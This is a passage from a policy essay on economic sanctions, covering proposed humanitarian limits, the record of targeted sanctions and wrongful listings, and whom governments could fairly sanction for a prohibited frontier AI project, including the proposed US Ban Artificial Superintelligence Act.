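Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, want governments to agree a treaty that would limit all sanctions, whoever imposes them. Alistair Millar is president of the Fourth Freedom Forum, an American organisation that studies sanctions, and Nathanael Tilahun teaches international law at the University of Essex. George Lopez, who had defended sanctions against Joy Gordon in 1999, advised them. Their treaty would rest on six principles:

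1. Food, medicine, water and sanitation are always exempt, and so are education and housing, with few or no licences.
2. Senders distinguish between decision makers and civilians, avoid sectors that civilians need to survive, and keep sanctions as narrow as possible.
3. No sender may take measures that would foreseeably collapse a currency, public utilities, health funding or basic government.
4. Systems on which the world economy depends, such as critical financial infrastructure, civil aviation and internet cables, stay out of sanctions altogether.
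5. Senders assess the effect on civilians before they impose a measure that threatens essential goods or services, and regularly afterwards. The assessment includes overcompliance.
6. An international body of independent experts hears complaints and can recommend changing or suspending a sanction.

Governments that use sanctions resist limits of this kind. According to Millar and Tilahun, these governments argue that sparing civilians from all effects would defeat the purpose, since sanctions are supposed to impose costs until the target changes its behaviour. International law already forbids responses that violate fundamental human rights, and the official commentary gives extreme examples such as starvation. Some governments go further and regard any amount of economic pressure as lawful if it is needed to make the other state obey the law. They also blame the target's government for the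 suffering.

The governments have a point about the strictest version of the rule, because almost any sanction harms some innocent person, and a treaty that forbade this would forbid sanctions. But Millar and Tilahun propose a narrower rule, which would let senders target responsible people and firms and would prohibit the kind of collapse that happened in Iraq. The claim that anything necessary is lawful is much weaker, because a sender can nearly always say that a little more pressure is necessary. The sender is also still responsible for the harm it causes when the target is guilty, as it was in Iraq.

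The fourth principle is the most open to objection. Shutting banks out of international payment networks is one of the strongest sanctions available, so the countries that control the networks would give up a great deal by accepting this principle. Protecting all critical infrastructure, regardless of how its owner uses it, might also be unwise. The second, third and fifth principles don't depend on the fourth, and a government could adopt them immediately.

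Millar and Tilahun admit that a treaty is highly unlikely any time soon. They suggest starting with a voluntary code among like-minded states, and list steps that existing offices could take now. For example, the US Treasury's sanctions office and American bank regulators could jointly tell banks that lawful humanitarian payments won't expose them to secondary sanctions, and publish examples. If this cut the perceived risk of a fine in the insulin case above to one in a hundred thousand, the expected cost would fall to $100 and the bank would make money by accepting.

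### An assessment before the order

Suppose that a country of 50 million people, where 400,000 die in an ordinary year, shelters a firm that has trained a model above an AI limit. One official proposes a ban on buying the country's oil and on dealing with its central bank. Another proposes to freeze the firm's accounts and refuse it chips. Before choosing, their government could work through these steps:

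1. Write down what each measure is supposed to stop, how, and by when. If it works only when ordinary people suffer, say so.
2. Trace each of the four paths in the table above, using the country's own trade, budget and health data.
3. Make a rough estimate of deaths from the experience of similar countries, as a range.
4. Ask banks, insurers, shippers and aid agencies what they would actually do, and assume that many will refuse lawful business.
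5. Write the exemptions and test them with a real order for a real hospital before the sanction begins.
6. Set warning levels, such as a certain number of essential drugs out of stock, at which the sanction is suspended or changed.
7. Publish the assessment where possible, and repeat it at least once a year.

For the oil ban, the averages from Rodríguez and colleagues suggest about 15,000 extra deaths a year, with a range of roughly 9,000 to 20,000. This estimate is crude but still much better than none. The true uncertainty is wider than the range, which covers only statistical error in the average, because the country may be unlike the average. The forecaster should raise the estimate if oil funds most of the country's budget and it imports most of its food, and lower it if the country has good reserves and a competent health ministry.

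No average fits the freeze or the chip refusal well, so the official has to look at particulars, such as whether the firm also runs a hospital's payroll, who loses a job, and whether banks will start refusing other customers from the same country. The toll is probably far smaller, but the official shouldn't assume it is zero without checking.

The people who run the sanctions shouldn't assess the harm to civilians, because they have a reason to find little of it. Millar and Tilahun would keep the assessment independent of the policy offices and have it draw on UN agencies and on aid groups working in the country. AI also leaves less time for assessment. If a firm can build a data centre in four months, a government can't spend a year assessing its response, so it would need to prepare assessments for likely targets in advance and update them.

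### If the measure cuts off AI services

A sender might also stop its companies from providing AI services to a country, whether to deny a developer useful tools or to put pressure on its government. Traditional exemptions for food and medicine would do little for a hospital whose software had stopped working. Extending the categories that Millar and Tilahun want to protect gives a tentative list of what civilians would need:

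- hospital and pharmacy systems, including those that read scans, check drug doses and keep patient records
- emergency call centres, outbreak monitoring, and weather and disaster warnings
- systems that run water, sewage, electricity and fuel supplies
- software that manages food deliveries, farm supplies, wages, pensions and ordinary payments
- translation and logistics tools for aid agencies
- schools, and speech or vision tools that disabled people rely on
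- security updates for all of these, since an unpatched hospital is an easy target for criminals

The exemption has to cover the cloud accounts, payments and technical support behind each service, or it will fail as medicine exemptions have. A sender should also give notice, because a hospital needs time to replace its software. The sender should tell providers in writing that they may keep serving exempt customers. Otherwise a cloud company may find it simpler to close every account in the country.

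A forbidden laboratory might use a hospital's account to write code or generate training data. But reading X-rays takes little computing power compared with training a large model, so providers could host the models themselves, cap each customer's use at a level that fits its work, and investigate sudden jumps, all without reading patients' records. A developer might still get some useful help this way, but the sender should accept a small amount of such misuse rather than cut off a hospital's access.

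## Sanctions on named people and companies

Humanitarian exemptions are meant to reduce the harm from sanctions on a whole country. After the sanctions on Iraq, governments also turned to targeted sanctions, hoping these would need fewer such corrections. Targeted sanctions do less harm than an embargo, but they seldom change what a government does, and some have since expanded until they affect whole populations again.

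### From embargoes to lists

The Security Council imposed its last comprehensive embargo in 1994. According to the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), all the Council's later sanctions were targeted. But the early resolutions on targeted sanctions often left banks and border officials to work out what to freeze and whom to stop, so three European governments brought together diplomats, scholars and other experts to write better ones.

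Switzerland began the Interlaken process on financial sanctions in 1998. In 2001 it commissioned a manual from experts at Brown University that included a model Security Council resolution. Germany's Bonn-Berlin process covered arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden's Stockholm process covered how the UN and its members carry out sanctions.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner explains in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011) why almost everyone accepted the idea of targeted sanctions. Russia, China and France were frustrated that they couldn't change the sanctions on Iraq once they had approved them, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep sanctions available. Targeted measures let the first three cooperate without losing valuable trade, and human rights groups could support them too.

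An asset freeze leaves people as the owners of their property but stops them from selling or spending it, and forbids everyone else to pay them. At the UN, a listing works roughly like this:

1. A government proposes a name to the Security Council committee that runs the programme, with a statement of its case. It may keep much of the evidence secret.
2. The committee's fifteen members have a set time to object, which is ten working days for the list of people linked to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. If nobody objects, the name goes on the list.
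3. The UN publishes the name, usually with a short summary of the reasons, and asks the person's country to tell them.
4. Every member state must freeze the person's money without delay and, if there is a travel ban, refuse them entry.
5. The person can ask for permission to spend money on food, rent, medicine and lawyers.
6. The name stays until the committee agrees to remove it. Since it works by consensus, one member can usually block a removal.

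The United States, the European Union and Britain also keep their own lists, which they can add to without anyone else's consent. A sender with evidence against an AI company would probably use its own list, because any committee member could block a listing at the UN.

Governments can list people quickly because they don't have to prove a case first. Moiseienko's *Crime and Sanctions* gives "credible evidence" and "reasonable grounds to suspect" as typical standards. *Sanctions as Unfunded Mandates* adds that the decision usually rests on intelligence, and that courts and officials in other countries have to deal with the legal uncertainty afterwards.

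### How often they work

The largest study of UN targeted sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials. Some UN programmes run for twenty years and change their aims, so the Consortium divided 23 programmes from 1991 to 2014 into 63 episodes, starting a new episode whenever the mix of measures or the main purpose changed.

The researchers judged each purpose of a sanction separately. A sanction coerces when the target changes its conduct, constrains when the forbidden activity becomes harder or more expensive for the target, and signals when it marks the target as having broken an international norm. Coercing amounts to pressure, and constraining is close to denial.

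Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, report that the sanctions succeeded 10 percent of the time when the aim was to coerce, which would be about six of 63 episodes, and 27 percent of the time when it was to constrain or signal.

These rates are less reliable than they look. In 2012, with 56 episodes in the database, the consortium's preliminary figures were 13 percent for coercing, 42 percent for constraining and 43 percent for signalling. Seven more episodes can't explain so large a fall, so the researchers must have revised their assessments of some earlier ones. They also had to judge how much the sanctions contributed to each outcome, and all of the first 56 episodes involved other measures, such as negotiations, threats or peacekeeping. But the Security Council usually acts when a situation is already dire, so a low success rate doesn't prove that sanctions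 are a bad instrument.

Drezner concludes that targeted sanctions are more humane than comprehensive ones but no better at winning concessions, and in many ways worse. He cites a finding that arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time. Financial sanctions hurt the economies of Iran and North Korea, but by 2011 neither had conceded anything because of them. Libya, the usual example of success, gave up its support for terrorism and later its weapons programmes. It did so after secret talks and under the unspoken threat of an invasion like the one in Iraq, so the sanctions were only part of the reason. Even Cortright and Lopez, who did much to promote targeted sanctions, concluded from the UN's record in the 1990s that comprehensive ones had been more effective.

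Drezner argues that targeted sanctions can succeed only if a ruler's supporters become unhappy enough to push for a change, which the ruler can prevent by compensating them. Broader sanctions can also work through popular unrest or a change of government. He is probably right, but those additional routes work by making ordinary people suffer, which is what Gordon objected to.

His review cites two studies that found comprehensive embargoes ended civil wars sooner. If they are right, targeted sanctions might sometimes leave more people dead, which would weaken the humanitarian case for preferring them. However, civil wars are very different from a dispute over a data centre.

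He also thinks that targeted sanctions survive partly because they suit the governments that impose them. They satisfy demands for action, attract little criticism and disrupt little trade, so a government can leave them in place for years. Countries that impose arms embargoes have even become more satisfied with them over time.

Later work hasn't been much more encouraging. In 2019 the *Introduction to the Symposium on Unilateral Targeted Sanctions* called the effectiveness of such sanctions "at best unclear". The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Refining the Logic of Targeted Asset Freezes*, published a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, argues that freezing the assets of Russia's elite does little to change the government's course. Governments have even listed people unlikely to own anything abroad. The article recommends listing fewer people, chosen because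 their businesses bring in revenue for the state, supply the war or help others evade sanctions.

According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, about 40 percent of successes in changing a target's behaviour come in the first year of a sanction, while about 60 percent of failures have lasted more than three years. Targets comply more readily with a narrow demand, such as handing over suspects, than with a vague one. For an AI project, a narrow demand could be to stop a particular training run and admit inspectors. Sanctions hurt most when they are unexpected, because a target that has been warned can move its money.

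Targets with a strong ideological commitment are almost impossible to coerce. Some AI developers believe that their work will decide the future of humanity, and they may be closer to these targets than to an ordinary company that answers to shareholders. An asset freeze against them should aim to stop the project from paying its suppliers, whether or not its directors change their minds.

### Who else a listing harms

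United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) calls targeted sanctions "discriminating policy measures", but its definition includes restrictions on entire sectors and on regions of a country. A ban on a country's main industry isn't discriminating in any useful sense.

Philosophers who apply just war principles to targeted sanctions have reached different conclusions. In *Still Unjust, Just in Different Ways* (2019), Early and Schulzke hold these sanctions to the same standards as military force, so they allow them only in defence against an aggressor. They think targeted sanctions could meet these standards in theory, but are very pessimistic about whether particular ones do.

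*Economic sanctions and just war theory* (2024), by Marinovic and colleagues, is more favourable but defends only "specific targeted sanctions", meaning those on individuals and on goods that make human rights violations easier. It argues that these satisfy the principles of discrimination and proportionality, while sanctions on sectors or on dual-use goods such as oil don't, and that nobody can justify using the latter when a fairer kind exists.

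The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Marinovic and colleagues defend a type of sanction, while Early and Schulzke judge the sanctions governments actually impose, which often don't fit that type. Marinovic and colleagues also concede that there isn't enough evidence to say whether specific targeted sanctions have a reasonable chance of success, which weakens the last step of their argument. A fairer measure rules out a harsher one only if it has some prospect of achieving the same aim, and given the consortium's figures, a sender could reasonably doubt that it does. Their argument does put the burden of proof on the sender, who should have to explain why a narrow list would not be enough.

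Sanctions on named people can also affect those who live with them. When Britain froze the assets of men suspected of links to al-Qaeda, the Treasury attached conditions to their wives' welfare benefits. One woman could withdraw only £10 in cash for each member of her household, had to pay for everything else by debit card, and had to send the Treasury her receipts every month. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the freeze did not apply to the wives' benefits.

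Sanctions on a large company can affect a great many people. On 6 April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire it accused of acting for senior Russian officials, and on companies he controlled. One of them was Rusal, which made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium and employed about 60,000 people. Foreigners who kept dealing with it risked American penalties.

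Traders stopped buying Rusal's metal, and within two weeks the price of aluminium had risen by as much as roughly 30 percent. Carmakers and other manufacturers in Europe feared shortages. Rusal's alumina refinery in Ireland, which employed several hundred people, might have had to close. Less than three weeks after listing the company, the US Treasury gave customers several more months to wind down their contracts. It said it was not targeting the people who depended on Rusal, and offered to remove the company from the sanctions list if Deripaska gave up control.

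Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70 percent to less than 45, and the US Treasury took both companies off its sanctions list in January 2019. He stayed on the list, sued the Treasury that March, and lost.

The Rusal case went better than it might have. The demand was narrow, the company kept operating, and Deripaska gave up control within nine months. But the Treasury seems not to have worked out beforehand who depended on Rusal, and it protected them only after markets panicked. Russian policy didn't change. The threat to workers might have helped the Treasury by giving Deripaska a reason to settle, although he also stood to lose a lot of his own money.

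A sender that wants to list a large AI company should expect similar trouble. The division that trains models may share accounts, buildings and owners with one that runs a cloud service for thousands of shops and clinics. Where possible, the sender should list the subsidiary or the executives rather than the parent. If it has to list the parent, it should publish the permissions customers need on the day of the listing.

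### When the list is wrong

Unlike an embargo, a listing is an accusation against one person, usually made without a trial. Its effects are social as well as financial. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that some people whom the Security Council listed for financing terrorism felt no shame about it, but their neighbours shunned them. An innocent person who was listed would be shunned too.

In October 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with interests in Europe, on its al-Qaeda list, which required the EU to freeze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was, and no court had heard any. He sued in the EU's courts and lost in 2005, when the judges ruled that they had almost no power to review an order from the Security Council.

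In September 2008 the Court of Justice reversed this. It accepted that a government need not warn people before it first freezes their assets, since they would move the money. But the government must soon afterwards give them reasons and a chance to answer, and the EU had done neither. The court also held that it could review EU laws even when they carried out a UN decision. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix its procedure.

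The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, read his reply, and froze his assets again. He sued again. In July 2013 the court ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid enough factual basis. It found that none of the reasons against Kadi did, because one was too vague to answer and the EU had no evidence for the others. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

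The Security Council responded to cases like this by creating the office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. Listed people can petition the Ombudsperson directly. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments for about four months, discusses it with the petitioner for about two, and recommends whether to keep the name on the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the committee agree to keep the name or one of them sends the matter to the Security Council.

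Most petitions to the Ombudsperson have ended in removal from the list. The Ombudsperson asks whether there are sufficient grounds for listing today, so a removal doesn't show that the person was innocent when the committee listed them. The office is an improvement on what Kadi faced, but governments decide what secret information to share with it, the post stood empty for almost a year from August 2017, and it covers only the list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

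What a wrongly listed person can do depends on who made the list:

| List | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| UN, Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Petition the Ombudsperson | Petition again with new information, or challenge the freeze in national or EU courts |
| UN, other programmes | Write to the UN's Focal Point for De-listing, which takes the request to the governments concerned | Challenge the freeze in national or EU courts |
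| European Union | Ask the Council of the EU to reconsider | Sue in the EU's General Court |
| United States | Petition the Treasury's sanctions office | Sue in a federal court, where judges give the Treasury a great deal of latitude |
| Britain | Ask the minister for a review | Ask a court to review the minister's decision |

While challenging a listing, a sanctioned person needs a licence to pay for rent and lawyers. Someone whose bank has confused them with a listed person of the same name can ask the authorities to confirm the mistake, which is much quicker. Compensation is rare and small. When the EU wrongly listed an Iranian engineering company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, its court awarded the company €50,000 for the damage to its reputation and nothing for lost business.

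Any list that enforced an AI limit would have the same problems. Evidence of a hidden cluster would often come from spies or satellites, as evidence about terrorism does, and a government would be reluctant to show it to a company's lawyers. Delay would also do more damage, because the Ombudsperson's procedure takes over half a year even without setbacks, and a small laboratory that can't pay its staff for that long will close even if it wins.

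A better arrangement would let those imposing sanctions freeze assets first, but require them to give reasons within days and to show their evidence to an independent reviewer with security clearance within a few weeks. The draft AI agreements list asset restrictions and visa bans among their first steps but include no such requirements.

### Back to whole economies

A sanction on a single institution can affect everyone in the country. In *The Not So Targeted Instrument of Asset Freezes* (2019), Joy Gordon gives as examples a central bank, a national oil company and a national shipping line. Foreign banks can then overcomply by leaving the country altogether.

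A central bank holds reserves of gold and foreign currency, and keeps much of the foreign currency abroad. It uses these reserves to pay for imports when export earnings fall short and to buy its own currency when its value is falling. If other governments freeze the reserves, it can do neither. The currency is then likely to fall and imports to become more expensive, as they do under an embargo.

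*Seizing Central Bank Assets* lists several cases from the past fifteen years. In 2011, the United States froze the assets of Syria's central bank and the Arab League banned transactions with it. The EU froze the bank's assets in 2012. The United States froze the assets of Iran's central bank in 2012, released them from 2016 to 2018, and then froze them again. It froze the assets of Afghanistan's central bank in 2022.

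Sanctions can also widen one product at a time. By the end of 2017 the Security Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, gold, seafood and textiles, capped its oil imports, and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home. Each step targeted particular goods or people, but together they covered most of the country's exports.

Russia is the largest example. *Watershed Moment for Sanctions* describes how sanctions imposed before 2022 over Crimea, cyberattacks and human rights grew into a "tsunami" after the invasion of Ukraine. Within days, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total, and they soon cut several large banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

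An American official said that the sanctions on Russia avoided even the appearance of targeting ordinary Russians. In *Russia, Ukraine, and the Demise of Smart Sanctions* (March 2022), Gordon found this impossible to believe. She called broad sanctions "counter-discriminate" because the poor and the sick suffer first and the powerful last. She warned that the sanctions would probably deprive Russians of basic human rights, as sanctions had in Iraq.

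This was too pessimistic about Russia. The central bank raised its interest rate to 20 percent, the government limited how much money could leave the country, and the rouble returned to its pre-war value within about two months. The economy shrank by one or two percent that year. But Russia was still selling oil and gas, largely because Europe needed them, as Gordon herself pointed out, and it had other reserves that the West couldn't freeze.

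Afghanistan had much less to fall back on. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, the country lost the use of about $7 billion in reserves held in the United States, which Washington formally froze the following February. Afghan banks limited withdrawals, and many people couldn't reach their savings. Foreign aid, which had paid for most public spending, largely stopped at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the hunger that followed came from the freeze. The two cases suggest that freezing reserves hurts people most in countries that are already poor.

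The freeze on Russia's reserves was partly denial, because it kept money from a government that was fighting a war. But if the countries imposing it also hope that a falling currency will turn Russians against their rulers, the freeze is also pressure on a whole population.

The law does little to stop targeted measures from growing in this way. Tilahun and Okafor, in *"Humanizing" Economic Sanctions?*, point out that sanctions law has no protected category like civilians in war, so a sender may later target a person or institution it now spares. Millar and Tilahun add that national courts seldom intervene because they defer to governments on foreign policy.

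Freezing a country's reserves would be a poor way to stop a state AI project. Even a project that cost $10 billion a year would take a small share of a large country's budget, and a government that thought it vital would fund it before pensions or imported medicine. The sanctioning countries might have to wreck the country's currency before the project ran short of money. They could hinder it more by freezing the accounts and front companies it uses to buy equipment abroad, if they can find them.

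## Deciding who may be sanctioned for a prohibited AI project

A sender that freezes a project's accounts and front companies has to name the people and firms covered. Hundreds or thousands of people might contribute to a forbidden training run, from the minister who approves the budget to the electrician who wires the building, and the sender needs a reason for including each one it lists.

### Three grounds for a listing

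Some people caused the violation, because their work or money helped it happen. Some are culpable, meaning they knew or should have known what they were contributing to, could reasonably have refused, and have no good excuse. Others could stop the violation, whether or not they helped start it. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political theorist David Miller considered similar grounds for deciding who ought to put right a bad situation, and concluded that none is enough alone.

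A personal listing should require culpability, together with either power over the project or a contribution that is hard to replace. A target who isn't culpable can fairly complain, and listing people who are useful to the project but blameless repeats, on a smaller scale, what Gordon objected to in embargoes. The other two conditions determine whether the sanction does any good. Pressure is pointless against someone who can't change what the project does, and denying the project a person's help is pointless if it could replace that person within a week. Listing culpable people who meet neither condition would only punish them, and courts are better suited to that.

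It is hard to say how much responsibility for a prohibited AI project should make someone liable to sanctions. Seth Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) raises the same problem about killing. If a little responsibility for an unjust war makes someone a legitimate target, many civilians become targets too. If it takes a lot, many soldiers are not legitimate targets. With AI, a low threshold would include everyone who paid for a chatbot, and a high one would exclude most of the engineers. But sanctions, unlike killing, can vary in severity. A sender can freeze all of an executive's assets, refuse an engineer a visa and leave the customers alone.

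| Person | Helped to cause it? | Culpable? | Able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Yes, in a state project | Yes, if informed | Yes |
| Regulator | Seldom | If they hid a breach or took a bribe | Often |
| Executive | Yes | Yes, unless deceived | Yes |
| Senior researcher | Yes, and hard to replace | Usually | Partly, by leaving with others |
| Junior engineer | Slightly | Depends on what they knew | Only by reporting it |
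| Investor | Yes, if the firm received the money | Depends on what they knew | Only with a controlling stake |
| Chip or cloud supplier | Yes | If it ignored warning signs | Often, by cutting off supply |
| User | Barely | Rarely | No |
| Taxpayer | Barely, and by compulsion | No | No |

Executives who knowingly order a prohibited training run meet every test, so sanctions against them are the easiest to justify, while taxpayers and users are the easiest to exclude. The tests give conflicting results for people between these two groups.

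A regulator may have the power to shut down a cluster she did nothing to build. If she missed it because she had three inspectors for a whole country, she needs more inspectors, and freezing her savings would make no sense. If she knew about it and forged the inspection report, she could have stopped it and is also to blame.

Investors differ just as much in how they support and control a project. Buying newly issued shares in a laboratory gives it money for chips, while buying old shares from another shareholder gives it nothing directly. A founder with most of the votes can end the project, but a teacher whose pension fund owns 0.01 percent of the company can't. A sender should look for evidence of control and knowledge, because ownership alone doesn't establish either.

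Suppliers often contribute to a prohibited project innocently. A cloud company may not know what its customer is training, but it can usually stop the work within minutes of learning. It makes sense to warn a supplier first and to sanction it only if it keeps supplying the project.

Senior researchers are hard to replace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. The number who are essential may be smaller. David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of computing power, according to a note to *Article IX* of the treaty draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Losing ten such people might delay a project by months, while losing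 ten junior engineers probably wouldn't. But Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Fewer people would then be worth sanctioning, though those who give the orders still would be.

Junior engineers can help only by telling inspectors about the project, but threatening to sanction every employee gives them a reason to keep quiet.

### The scientists of Iran and North Korea

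The Security Council has already put scientists on sanctions lists for work that it had told their country to stop. In July 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and that December it froze the assets of 12 Iranians. Seven were listed because of the nuclear programme and the other five wholly or partly because of missiles. The seven, none of them a technician, included the head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, the manager of its construction, and a vice-president of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

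The published evidence against most of the people sanctioned was a job title. The title was meaningful evidence because international inspectors had visited Natanz and documented the work there, so anyone who ran the plant was running the activity that the Security Council had forbidden.

The evidence was thinner for secret work. In March 2007 the Council sanctioned Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a defence ministry scientist who had run the ministry's Physics Research Centre. It cited his position and Iran's refusal to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) interview him. The refusal was the government's, so it is weak evidence of what he had done. The listing looks justified in retrospect, since the IAEA reported in 2011 that he had led organised work relevant to nuclear weapons and that most of it stopped in 2003. But the Council published none of this when it listed him.

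The listings did very little to slow the programme. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at the time of the first list and about 19,000 by late 2013. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a scientist whom the Council listed with Fakhrizadeh, became head of the atomic energy organisation in 2011. Men like him probably had few assets abroad to lose. Restrictions on banking and oil probably did much more to bring about the 2015 deal, while doing far more harm to ordinary Iranians.

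In July 2009 the Council's North Korea committee listed its first five people. Two were directors in the country's atomic energy bureau, one was a former director of the nuclear centre at Yongbyon, and two ran trading companies. The former Yongbyon director, Ri Hong-sop, was photographed beside Kim Jong Un around the time of the country's sixth nuclear test in 2017. Listing the traders made more practical sense. One of them oversaw imports for uranium enrichment and needed foreign suppliers and banks, so an asset freeze could obstruct his work even if he never changed his mind. A project that smuggles AI chips would depend on similar people, so a sanctioning state should look for the project's buyers before its researchers.

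The UN Security Council did not list the leader of North Korea or Iran. The United States listed both on its own, Kim Jong Un in 2016 for human rights abuses and Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in 2019. A head of government who knowingly orders a forbidden AI project meets all three tests, so the objection to listing one is practical. That leader may have to sign the agreement that ends the dispute, and freezing his foreign assets seldom gives him a reason to.

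Personal sanctions might hurt AI researchers more than they hurt nuclear physicists. Many leading AI researchers own shares, keep money in several countries, attend conferences abroad and could find another job within a week. The threat of sanctions might therefore persuade some of them to leave a prohibited project, or never to join it. In 2019 the United States sanctioned 14 people linked to a defence research organisation that Fakhrizadeh had founded, and officials said they hoped to discourage younger scientists from working there. It is hard to tell from outside whether the sanctions discouraged any of them.

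Naming scientists may also put them in physical danger. A bomb wounded Abbasi-Davani in 2010, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi-Davani in an air strike in June 2025. There is no public evidence that the attackers needed the UN's list to find them. But putting AI researchers on a list would mean accusing them of endangering everyone alive, and some readers might take that as an invitation to attack them. Any assessment of proportionality has to include this risk. A bank needs a name to freeze an account, but not a photograph or a home address, and a government can refuse a visa without publishing anything.

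### Who to list for each kind of violator

In a state project, the best candidates for sanctions are the officials who direct the work and the agents who buy for it abroad. Scientists who work there are much weaker candidates, because they often can't leave and their government will compensate them for any losses from an asset freeze. If a government shelters a firm, those imposing sanctions can target the firm's executives and controlling owners, along with any minister who knowingly blocked an inspection. The rest of the government has only failed to act, which is a reason for diplomatic pressure but a weak one for freezing, say, the finance minister's assets.

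If the firm operates in a state that wants to enforce the limit, that state can prosecute it instead of imposing sanctions. A criminal defendant sees the evidence, and the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt before any punishment, whereas a sanctioned person starts losing money before contesting the listing. Courts can also stop the work quickly by ordering a company to shut down a computing cluster while the case goes on. *Article IX* requires each country to penalise forbidden research in proportion to the severity of the violation and strongly enough to deter it.

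Other governments should hold off on sanctions while a country's own legal proceedings over the project are honest. The International Criminal Court has a similar rule, and takes a case only when the state concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. If the country convicts a junior employee and lets the laboratory continue the project, foreign sanctions on the laboratory's directors become reasonable again.

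A loose group working on openly released models may have members in both cooperating and non-cooperating states. Those in cooperating states can be taken to court there. The others are hard to put on a sanctions list, more because they are anonymous than because their guilt is in doubt.

### Prison terms in the Sanders bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, shows what criminal penalties might look like. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the cap in the MIRI drafts, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. After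 that, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before they introduced the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for "persons" in general and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill they introduced distinguishes more carefully between offenders. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms apply to certain company decision makers, and to individuals outside any company, who break the law recklessly. Employees who don't make decisions would be banned from the AI industry for ten years, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, and a company could lose its authorisation and assets and be dissolved.

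It makes sense to treat decision makers differently from other staff, since they bear more of the blame and have the power to stop the project. The treatment of individuals outside companies is odder. A reckless hobbyist could go to prison for 20 years, while a salaried engineer who did the same work on a much larger system would have to find another career. The hobbyist makes his own decisions, which might justify a harsher penalty, but he also has far fewer chips. Ten years out of the field is also a severe penalty for a junior engineer, because few technical skills in AI stay useful that long.

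The sponsors compare the 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is the maximum in American law for helping a terrorist group or a hostile state with such a programme, though building an atomic weapon oneself carries at least 25. The crime in the bill is harder to recognise than building an atomic bomb, because the bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks. Developers might cross that line without knowing it. The threshold of 10^25 operations is much clearer, and a prosecutor would probably rely on it.

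As of 2 December 2026, neither chamber had voted on the bill. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the Senate version had not moved since it went to the commerce committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Donald Trump, who opposes heavy regulation of AI, could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The bill is therefore unlikely to become law before 2029 unless he changes his mind.

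Scher informally guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If 20,000 people mattered beforehand, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 of them, which is still more than Luan's 150. Research on crime finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so protecting whistleblowers may matter more than whether it is ten years or twenty.

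### People with an excuse

Some people who work on a state project have no real choice. The Soviet Union put imprisoned engineers to work in special design bureaus, and one of them, Sergei Korolev, later led its space programme. Orders alone are a weak excuse, and Scher suggests that world leaders should declare participation a serious offence even when a superior commands it. But a researcher whose family will suffer if he resigns isn't culpable, even though he has helped to cause the violation, and sanctioning him would punish him for being coerced. A travel ban would even help the government to keep him. Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which is kinder and more likely to deprive the project of a scientist.

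Other people will sincerely believe that their project is safe. Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car suffers a freak failure and veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive force, though blameless, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. Many philosophers find this too harsh when the force is deadly. Liability seems much less harsh when it only means a frozen research budget. An executive who sincerely thinks his model is harmless can't complain if someone stops the training run, but his sincerity is a good reason not to ruin him or put him in prison.

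A developer's sincere belief that a project is safe is only a limited excuse. An AI limit applies whatever the developer believes, and someone who has received a formal warning can no longer say that he didn't know about it. Several employees of leading laboratories have endorsed the Sanders bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he wasn't speaking for the company, thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A person who held that view and then joined a forbidden project would have less excuse than an optimist. But if only pessimists were culpable, executives would learn not to ask their safety teams difficult questions, so the test should be what a competent developer would have found out.

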